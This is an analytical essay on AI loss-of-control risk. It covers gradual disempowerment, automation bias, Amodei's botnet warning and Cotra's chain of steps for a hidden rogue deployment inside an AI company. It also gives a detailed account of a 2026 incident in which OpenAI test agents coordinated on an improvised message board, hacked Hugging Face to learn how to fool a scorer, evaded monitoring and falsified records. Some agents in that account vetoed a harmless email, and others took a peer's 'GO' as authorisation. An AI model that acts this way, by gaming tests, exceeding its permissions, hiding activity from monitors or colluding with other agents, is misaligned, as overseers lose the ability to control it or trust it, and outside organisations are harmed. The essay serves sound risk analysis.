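On this view, the danger can grow even if companies are too sensible to put an untried model in charge of a power grid. Stix and colleagues expect even careful organisations to loosen their restrictions on AI systems over time, because restrictions make the systems less useful and the gain from loosening them grows as models improve. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms that insist on strict human oversight will probably lose business to firms that do not. They think countries will feel the same pressure from their rivals.

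Better models do not necessarily solve this problem. Because they make fewer mistakes, people give them more important work, where each mistake does more harm. If the error rate falls tenfold while the harm per error rises a hundredfold, total harm rises tenfold.

Permissions may also be easier to grant than to take back. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied the controls on coding agents inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The documents named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to reduce it. They also described reviewers who check each change to the code, but nobody who checks the combined effect of many small changes to the rules. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have such people without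 saying so in public.

An obvious answer is to withhold the permissions, following the principle of least privilege. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put this first among ten principles for managing AI agents in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This record gives little reason to assume that people will withhold permissions even when they can. Withholding them also means giving up the good an AI system could do in a hospital or a power station. And a more capable system might talk people into giving it permissions, or get around the restrictions by hacking.

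The pressure to loosen restrictions varies by sector. Households usually cannot switch to another power grid, so a grid operator that automates slowly loses few customers, but a trading firm or air force that does so may lose to a faster rival. The argument from competition is therefore more convincing for finance and defence than for electricity or water.

### How a fault spreads

Carlucci and colleagues look for accidents that arise from interactions between working parts, and find that delay is one of the main dangers. The public documents they used mention monitoring that takes 30 minutes to respond. That would be fast enough for many human activities, but an AI system that takes a million actions a day takes more than 20,000 in half an hour, and other automated systems may already have reacted to the results. Pressing the stop button at that point is the right response, but it comes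 too late, much as Wiener feared.

However, several features of infrastructure can keep a fault from spreading. Power companies use different equipment, some control systems have no connection to the internet, and regulators in many sectors require tests and backups. An outage also prompts operators to disconnect the faulty part and regulators to ask why it failed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises well-known scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes matters worse.

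These barriers help only where systems are actually separate. Two power companies with different equipment may rent computing from the same cloud provider or rely on the same AI model, so a single fault can hit both without passing from one to the other. Keeping systems separate also costs money, which discourages organisations from doing it. How far organisations have already connected AI to such systems varies by sector.

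Nobody has a sound estimate of how likely a catastrophic cascade is. Carlucci and colleagues considered calculating the probability of loss of control but decided against it, partly because there is no established way to break the process into steps and partly because there are no past catastrophes to learn from. That record is mildly reassuring about AI as people have used it so far, but it is weak evidence about much more powerful systems with much wider permissions.

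### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for the point at which an AI system has enough capability, access and permissions to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, or could obtain them without further human help. They compare it to a bomb that needs only a spark. People might create this state by connecting AI to more and more important systems, or an AI system might create it by acquiring resources nobody meant it to have.

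Either misalignment or a plain malfunction could trigger a loss of control. Stix and colleagues give an example of a malfunction from the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked what a certain rare string of characters referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Its training had left it with no sensible way to handle the string, and it was not pursuing a goal of its own. Solving misalignment would not remove such faults, and since people usually discover them only when they occur, nobody can prove in advance that a system has none. Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that most paths from there eventually lead to a loss of control.

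The word "eventually" depends on an assumption about how the risk changes. If the chance of disaster were 1% every year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century would be about 63%. But if the chance started at 1% and engineers halved it each year, the total would stay below 2% however long people waited. Commercial aviation shows that an industry can keep reducing a risk for decades. Stix and colleagues reply, in effect, that the risk from AI does not fall steadily, because every new model, connection or permission changes it. They recommend avoiding the state of vulnerability if possible. If that fails, people would have to keep preventing disaster indefinitely through testing, monitoring, limits on what AI can do, and emergency plans.

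A more basic difficulty is that a malfunction may not amount to a loss of control. Operators can unplug a model that produces nonsense. The blackout it started might continue, but the AI would no longer be operating outside anyone's control, so the stricter definition would not count this as a loss of control. The argument is stronger if operators cannot unplug the model without causing serious harm. A power company that has run its grid with AI for ten years might have nobody left who can run it by hand, in which case it could still switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout.

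### AI can also make infrastructure safer

The calculation for the grid left out what would happen without the AI. If engineers running the same grid by hand let ten $10 million mistakes through each day, the AI would save $90 million a day, and refusing to connect it would be more dangerous than connecting it. AI can also help defend infrastructure from attack. The Singapore Consensus calls for AI tools that let people repair security flaws faster, including in critical infrastructure. It also reports that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps defenders if they repair the flaws before attackers use them.

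This is a strong objection to any general ban on AI in infrastructure, but a weaker argument that the danger does not grow. A system can prevent many small accidents and still make a very large one possible, and years of good results may persuade the operator to give up the manual methods needed in such an accident. A company can avoid part of this problem by using AI only to advise its engineers, but then safety depends on whether the engineers really check the advice.

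### Whether people go on checking

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a randomised experiment on 2,784 people in the United States, described in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors.

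Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those with the extra work rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and that difference disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account. The missed errors would still matter on a power grid, where letting a bad action through usually does far more harm than delaying a good one.

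People who liked AI missed more errors than people who distrusted it. But Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for only 1,230 of the participants and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Neither did starting with three wrong figures in a row, which might have been expected to make people more careful.

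Participants caught about 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and 77% of numbers from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the emissions reporting rules to recognise. In the illustrative grid, people miss 10% of unwanted actions, and the average harm is $10 million a day. If they missed 69%, as these participants did with the hardest errors, the average harm would rise to $69 million a day.

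Grid engineers know much more about their work than people doing a short online task for £1.95, and other research suggests that such expertise reduces automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers seven studies in which experts did tasks that matched their real work. Three found much weaker evidence of automation bias than studies of other people had, and four found none. People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice from an AI system than to follow incorrect advice.

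Automation bias is therefore real but not universal. The experiments are also a limited guide to passive loss of control. The West Point comparison tested whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook a problem that the machine does not flag. A task with ten tables also cannot show how carefully an engineer will check suggestions after a year in which almost all of them have been right.

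The law has begun to address the problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not explain how, and that providers may do no more than issue a warning. A warning is unlikely to help someone who has to approve two hundred decisions in a morning.

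### Loss of skill

Overseers who stay alert may still lose the ability to judge what they see. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of working with it. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more gave answers that indicated weaker critical thinking. The second finding is weak evidence because participants assessed themselves, and people who think less critically may use AI more. The clinical result is more worrying because it concerns a skill that can save lives, but a single study cannot show how large or lasting the effect is.

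A hospital could still work without AI after a decline of that size. The decline matters for control because people who take over from a faulty system need, at short notice, the skills they have neglected while relying on it. Some researchers propose "reliance drills", in which organisations test whether staff depend too heavily on AI. These would take up working time, and staff who use AI for convenience may resent going without it.

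### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry about dependence from particular organisations to society as a whole. They call the process gradual disempowerment, and it needs neither a sudden jump in AI's abilities nor an AI system that seeks power. They think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also cannot function without human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence may matter more.

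Workers in the United States have received around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Businesses therefore need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would have less reason to make what people need.

Governments depend on people too. They collect taxes from workers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less answerable to citizens, which shows what may happen when this dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. A harmful ideology has always needed people to spread it, which limited the damage it could do, but AI systems could spread one without them.

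The obvious remedy, having one part of society correct another, has weaknesses. If a government taxed AI companies and shared the money with citizens, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could also use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost their influence. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. In the extreme version, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these resources to more profitable uses.

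*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a variant in which small disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. A society with experienced engineers and working backups would survive an AI fault in its infrastructure that could ruin a society that had lost both.

### Would people let it happen?

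AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* summarizes the case that people will hand most decisions to more competent machines. It also includes a counterargument, that people already own software, such as spreadsheets, that is far better than they are at many tasks, and owning it has not generally disempowered them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, while AI may eventually do nearly all of the work. That difference is real, but it makes their argument depend on a forecast about AI's abilities, unlike the simpler argument about faults in infrastructure.

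The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. It adds that well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish or incompetent people, so refusing to hand over any decisions could be a serious mistake. The extra time is a real advantage over a sudden AI takeover, but people would meanwhile be losing the economic and political influence they would need to respond. If only one country restrained AI, it might also fall behind the others.

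Jedlička doubts that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as it does in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, because new technologies have historically met organised resistance and spread at different speeds in different countries. This is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process, and argue that those who tried would lose out to competitors. But they give few reasons to think this would always happen. Jedlička does not find the prospect of resistance comforting either, because fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by causing a panic.

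Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by tracking how many major business decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A fall in the share of income that goes to labour is another possible sign of lost influence, because that share has long been stable. But it would come late, since a company can hand a decision to AI years before it stops paying the person who used to make it.

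## The view that a capable AI could gain access nobody gave it

Under the infrastructure view, a power company should keep AI away from its switching equipment. Some people doubt that this is enough, because human hackers break into companies' systems without being given access, and a sufficiently capable AI system could do the same.

An AI system might gain unauthorized access in two main ways. Agents could hack large numbers of other people's computers over the internet, or they could take control of the AI company's computers they run on, and later of the new models the company builds. The arguments for both possibilities draw on the events of July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

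### Amodei's botnet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted by Carl Franzen in VentureBeat, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, 2026). He was describing what agents could do, and gave no probability that they would do it. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

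Botnets are common. They are networks of devices that someone has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an explainer on Amodei's warning published by the Chinese outlet 字母榜, describes a police operation in March 2026 against four botnets that had infected over 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. A decade earlier, the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. Mirai spread automatically without AI. AI agents could be more flexible, looking for a different way into each machine and changing their approach when defenders responded. But even 3 million devices are a tiny fraction of the billions online.

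For the warning to come true, agents would have to attack computers that nobody told them to attack, break into a very wide range of systems, keep their access when defenders responded, and have enough computing power to keep running.

The July attack is good evidence that agents will sometimes attack computers without being told to. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, points out that the attack happened during a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do and that the test environments were extremely lax. These are reasons to expect such attacks to be rarer in ordinary use. They are less reassuring about the damage, because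 a botnet is just as harmful if its agents are only trying to finish a task. People can also direct agents to attack. Google and Anthropic described several cases in September in which criminals or governments used swarms of agents to automate their hacking.

The evidence that agents could break into a wide enough range of systems is much weaker. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said in effect that agents would not need to enter most of them, because a few widely used software providers would be enough for a global impact. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices. The outage showed how many organisations depend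 on a single supplier, but not how easily an attacker could get inside one.

There is some evidence that agents can be hard to remove. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, host Dwarkesh Patel cites Hugging Face's finding that the agents had set up programs on 11 machines that restarted themselves, so deleting them individually would not have worked. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main computer clusters. In his newsletter, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark discusses an experimental AI "worm", a program that spreads by copying itself. Its individual attempts to break in were unreliable, but it survived by making more copies. Clark thinks people may eventually need to release defensive agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells in a body. Still, holding on to 11 machines at one company is very different from holding on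 to millions of machines whose owners are all trying to remove the intruder.

The need for computing power is probably the best objection to Amodei. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operator little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and the computers to run them. Lee calls this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can notice them and cut them off. No provider can do that with an open-weight model, but somebody still has to pay for the computing.

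Agents might avoid paying by stealing computing power. A hacked camera cannot run a large model, so the agents would need more powerful machines. There are fewer of these, and their owners have more reason to watch them. But the agents might not need many, because a few agents could direct many simple devices. This check on agents also works only if the company that provides the model controls its own systems.

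Other critics complain that Amodei described no mechanism. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and said that anyone can invent such plots if they don't have to explain how the concept would become reality. This is a fair criticism. Amodei may have good reasons not to publish instructions for taking over the internet, and he has seen models that the public has not, but other people then have to rely on his judgement.

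The dispute is partly about what "take over" means. The idea that an AI could take over the whole internet has little support, but experts take much smaller attacks seriously. Madduluri believes that persistent swarms could do "many billions in damage today", and Jack Nelson of Ivanti says that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Both work for companies that sell security products, so they have some interest in alarming people, though Notch and Dhamani have the same interest and are sceptical. If Madduluri is right, the damage from a botnet covering a small part of the internet could exceed Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for loss of control.

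### Cotra's route through the AI company

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside investigators of the July attack. She worries more about what agents could do inside the company that runs them. The passage of her essay quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, together with her interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, gives roughly this chain of events:

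1. Agents inside an AI company start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of anyone responsible for them.
2. They keep it hidden, partly by interfering with the company's security and monitoring.
3. They bring newer and more capable models into the swarm, by giving them instructions or tampering with their training.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the swarm effectively controls the company and the development of future models.
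5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which allows the swarm to seize physical power.

To start a rogue deployment, AI agents must be able to launch other agents and have some reason to do so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The report may be incomplete, because the companies could withdraw from the exercise without explanation and remove non-public information.

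The July agents whose records Cotra studied lacked permission to launch more agents, but OpenAI reported that agents gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" between 13 and 19 July, which may have allowed them to launch others. Cotra thinks it "quite likely" that within six months agents will be able to maintain a hidden and lasting rogue deployment, unless security improves dramatically. This step has the best direct evidence of the five, at least for small deployments.

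METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*. In July, the agents with administrator access were so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff noticed them and quickly shut them down.

Cotra is only partly reassured by this. The agents expected an automated program to check their work, so they concentrated on fooling the program and barely considered people. The same models can discuss a user's family problems with some insight, and she thinks they might have tried just as hard to fool people if they had expected people to check. For instance, they might have read the staff's messages to find out whether anyone had noticed them. This is speculation, but plausible, since the agents did falsify some records of their own actions.

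Investigators may also have trouble trusting their tools. Cotra's team used an OpenAI model to read thousands of pages of records and could not rule out that it had misled them. Current models make so many accidental mistakes that a deliberate one might go unnoticed.

One incident is suggestive evidence that AI agents could capture later models. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found the message board that the earlier agents had used and built on their work. So a model can join another model's project without anyone asking it to. But these agents were trying to cheat on the same kind of test, so they had their own reason to join. Altering how a company trains its next model would be much harder, and the idea that agents could do it unnoticed is still conjecture.

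*Taking over the company's work.* AI companies are already handing over research to AI as fast as they can, so this trend is well supported. The chain also depends on people failing to notice that some of the agents are working for the swarm. Cotra thinks this could easily happen, because a hundred or even ten thousand rogue agents would be hard to find among all the agents doing legitimate work. Slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but she doubts it would guarantee discovery.

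*Seizing physical power* has the least support. It assumes that armed forces will need AI commanders and AI-controlled drones to remain competitive, and that they will all depend on models the swarm has captured. Rival countries and companies would have strong reasons to avoid that shared dependence by using different models.

A chain of this kind can be less likely than any of its steps. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole chain would have a 17% chance. At 90% per step, it would have a 59% chance. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The later steps might become easier after the earlier ones succeed, because a swarm that had captured better models could use them to hide. But discovery at any point could end the process.

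Cotra also considers rogue deployments outside AI companies, using stolen copies of a model or open-weight models. She regards internal rogue deployments as more dangerous because an AI company has an enormous supply of computing power, which agents could use if they obtained an employee's credentials. The company also trains the most capable new models, while agents elsewhere on the internet would have to find computers to run on and would fall behind as the company's models improved. This reasoning answers Lee's objection to Amodei, since a model provider can't serve as a chokepoint for a swarm that controls it.

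### More than halfway to a takeover?

Platformer quotes Cotra's impression that the events of July went "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI. She is comparing July's behaviour with the typical cheating of six months before, not estimating the chance of a takeover. In the earlier cases, a single agent might alter a test so that it passed. In July, over a thousand agents communicated, divided up work for days and tried to hide what they were doing. Cotra considers this a jump in scale, cooperation, deceptiveness, and the ambition and duration of the agents' unwanted goals. She thinks another jump of the same size could make agents try very hard to maintain a secret rogue deployment.

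The comparison supports her claim that behaviour changed quickly. The figure of "more than 50%" is harder to justify, because nobody knows how to measure how far cheating on a test is from taking over the world. Even after another jump in the same direction, agents would still have to complete the later steps of the chain, where they would have to deceive people who were looking for them.

Cotra argues that the agents would not need a new goal to start a rogue deployment. In July their only goal was to pass a test, and a rogue deployment would help with that because its agents could work on cheating without the time limits on the others. A swarm could begin for this trivial reason and later develop a tendency to preserve and expand itself. This makes the first step easier to believe, but whether such a tendency would develop is also unanswered.

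Patel goes slightly further in the essay that Platformer quotes. He writes that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting rogue deployments at OpenAI after 12 July, or even having copied their own parameters to other computers. He doubts that they did, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". This is a fairly weak reason, since a swarm waiting for better models would avoid causing visible damage. But a lack of evidence against a hidden deployment is not evidence that one exists, and OpenAI did find and stop the agents that had obtained administrator access.

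### How scarce is access?

To gain access by hacking, an attacker usually needs to find a software flaw and then develop an exploit, a way to use the flaw to do something the owner did not intend. If usable flaws were scarce and defenders repaired them quickly, even very capable agents would have trouble spreading.

AI has clearly become better at developing exploits. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations rather than the public because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement,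 particularly in simulated attacks that require many steps. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model the institute tested failed all ten.

The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

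Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites a steeper improvement on a test called CyberGym, where models went from succeeding on under 20% of flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the models receive a description of each flaw and have to make the program crash. This is closer to developing an exploit than to finding flaws, the skill Anthropic says the test measures. AI can probably do more now than Epoch AI's June review found, because companies have released stronger models since then.

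Software flaws are plentiful. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counts 93,450 flaws publicly recorded in 2026 up to 9 November.

VulnCheck is sceptical about the danger from the flaws Anthropic has found. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 recorded flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic. This is some evidence against an immediate crisis. But the count depends on what attackers have had the time and interest to use, and a swarm of agents would have much more time. Anthropic also looks for flaws in order to report them to people who can repair them, so the flaws it finds are not typical of those an attacker would find and keep secret.

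Finding flaws makes software safer only if somebody repairs them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public ledger:

| Findings in early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total reported by Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
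| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers look after a piece of software, often as volunteers. By these figures, they had fixed about 4% of the listed flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total rose by 11,813, but the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. Many findings may also be wrong. Curl's lead maintainer received 45 reports. Of the 34 published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Curl, though, has already had so much scrutiny that it probably has fewer real flaws left than most software.

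Even so, Anthropic said in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. An attacker needs only one that works. Delay also gives attackers more time to discover the same flaws independently, as other defenders seem to do. Anthropic marked 1,668 more findings as duplicates in about two months, and VulnCheck thinks other people often find and fix a flaw while Anthropic's report is waiting.

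AI may eventually speed up the repair of software flaws as much as it has sped up finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the software behaved. They often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw and left another open. These flaws were unusually complex, and newer models may do better, but for now defenders need skilled people to check the repairs.

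Counts of software flaws also leave out other ways to gain access, such as using stolen credentials, as the July agents did, or persuading a person to let an agent in. Ways in are therefore scarce in the best-defended systems and fairly plentiful elsewhere. This makes large and costly attacks plausible, but to take over the entire internet, agents would also have to defeat the best-defended systems.

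### Whether decisions about deployment set the limit

In the infrastructure view, the most harm AI can cause depends on where people decide to use it and what they let it do there. If a power company never connects an AI system to its grid, an AI fault cannot directly cause a blackout there. People who think AI could gain access nobody gave it believe the limit depends on how capable the strongest agents anywhere are, and on how secure the systems they can reach are. Agents from a laboratory in another country could attack a power company that had never bought an AI product. The company could protect itself by keeping its equipment entirely off outside networks, but this is much less convenient than not buying AI.

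The botnet in Amodei's warning is the clearest example of this difference, because it would spread through cameras, routers and servers whose owners never decided to give an AI system access. The owners' security decisions would still matter. So would AI companies' decisions about which models to build and how to test them, but the owners would have no control over those.

In Cotra's chain of events, agents take the first access without permission, and people provide much of the rest. The company keeps supplying computing power and handing over research, and governments choose to rely on its models. The company and governments could refuse at any of these points, as the infrastructure view recommends. But if the swarm were well hidden, they would have no particular reason to refuse, and each cautious decision to trust a model that had passed its tests could give the swarm more access.

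## Do today's AI systems do what people direct them to do?

Before July 2026, most experts thought that AI systems sometimes ignored instructions but were not capable enough to escape human control. The International AI Safety Report reached this judgement in February, and the Singapore Consensus, published in July, also considered current systems not capable enough for a loss of control. Two of the main reasons were that AI agents worked poorly on their own over long periods and that no AI system could combine all the skills it would need outside a laboratory.

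The point about long periods is now out of date. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company for about three days, and Anthropic has disclosed unauthorised break-ins in which a single agent worked for 10 to 34 hours. The point about combining skills has held up better. OpenAI's agents planned, divided up work and broke into a real company, but they made little effort to hide from people, and nobody has shown that they copied themselves to other computers. February's conclusion about loss of control in the strict sense is therefore still defensible. But a system too weak to escape control can still fail to do what people direct it to do, and there is now much more evidence of such failures.

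### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and that they would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

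Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. OpenAI's agents could not succeed and rarely gave up, so they kept looking for another way.

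Because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, it ran the test without most of the safeguards on its public products. It had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters that block dangerous activity. The agents also ran without ChatGPT's standing instructions, the automatic review of risky actions, and the program that monitors models' written reasoning.

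There had been warning signs for two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own, creating an improvised message board. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, as OpenAI admits in its technical report.

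The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then took the affected system offline and rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, which the managers in charge of the response had not realized existed. Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents set up a new board and got back onto the internet.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. The credentials were for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

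When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests, and on 20 July it linked the attack to its own agents. It told Hugging Face and made its role public on 21 July.

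OpenAI then deactivated the main model involved and paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reported that its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This probably makes the system look a little better than it is, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack. Even so, the delay seems to have been avoidable. For nearly two weeks, OpenAI's directions had failed and the people responsible did not see how badly, although parts of the company had seen worrying signs since May.

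### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI (2026) first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

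About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but most never used the board, so the fact that they took no part is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it sounds.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. An automated search of all the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none of them alerted anyone.

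A few agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as clearly unethical. Others set odd limits on what they would do. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea because the email might manipulate a real person. The first agent dropped the idea, though it was working from a computer that agents had already hacked.

Some agents also took direction from each other. According to OpenAI, one agent recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents did things that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group. No person had given these instructions. But OpenAI had trained its agents to work together on some other tasks,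 which may partly explain why they cooperated so willingly.

Training may also have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. This is the familiar problem of rewarding a stand-in, here a high score, instead of the real aim.

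The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which left out the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and could remove unpublished information from the report. The investigators could not run the main model and relied on AI to read most of the records, so their counts are approximate. Their finding that many agents recognised they were exceeding their task is better supported, because several separate records show it in the agents' own words.

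### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs examined.

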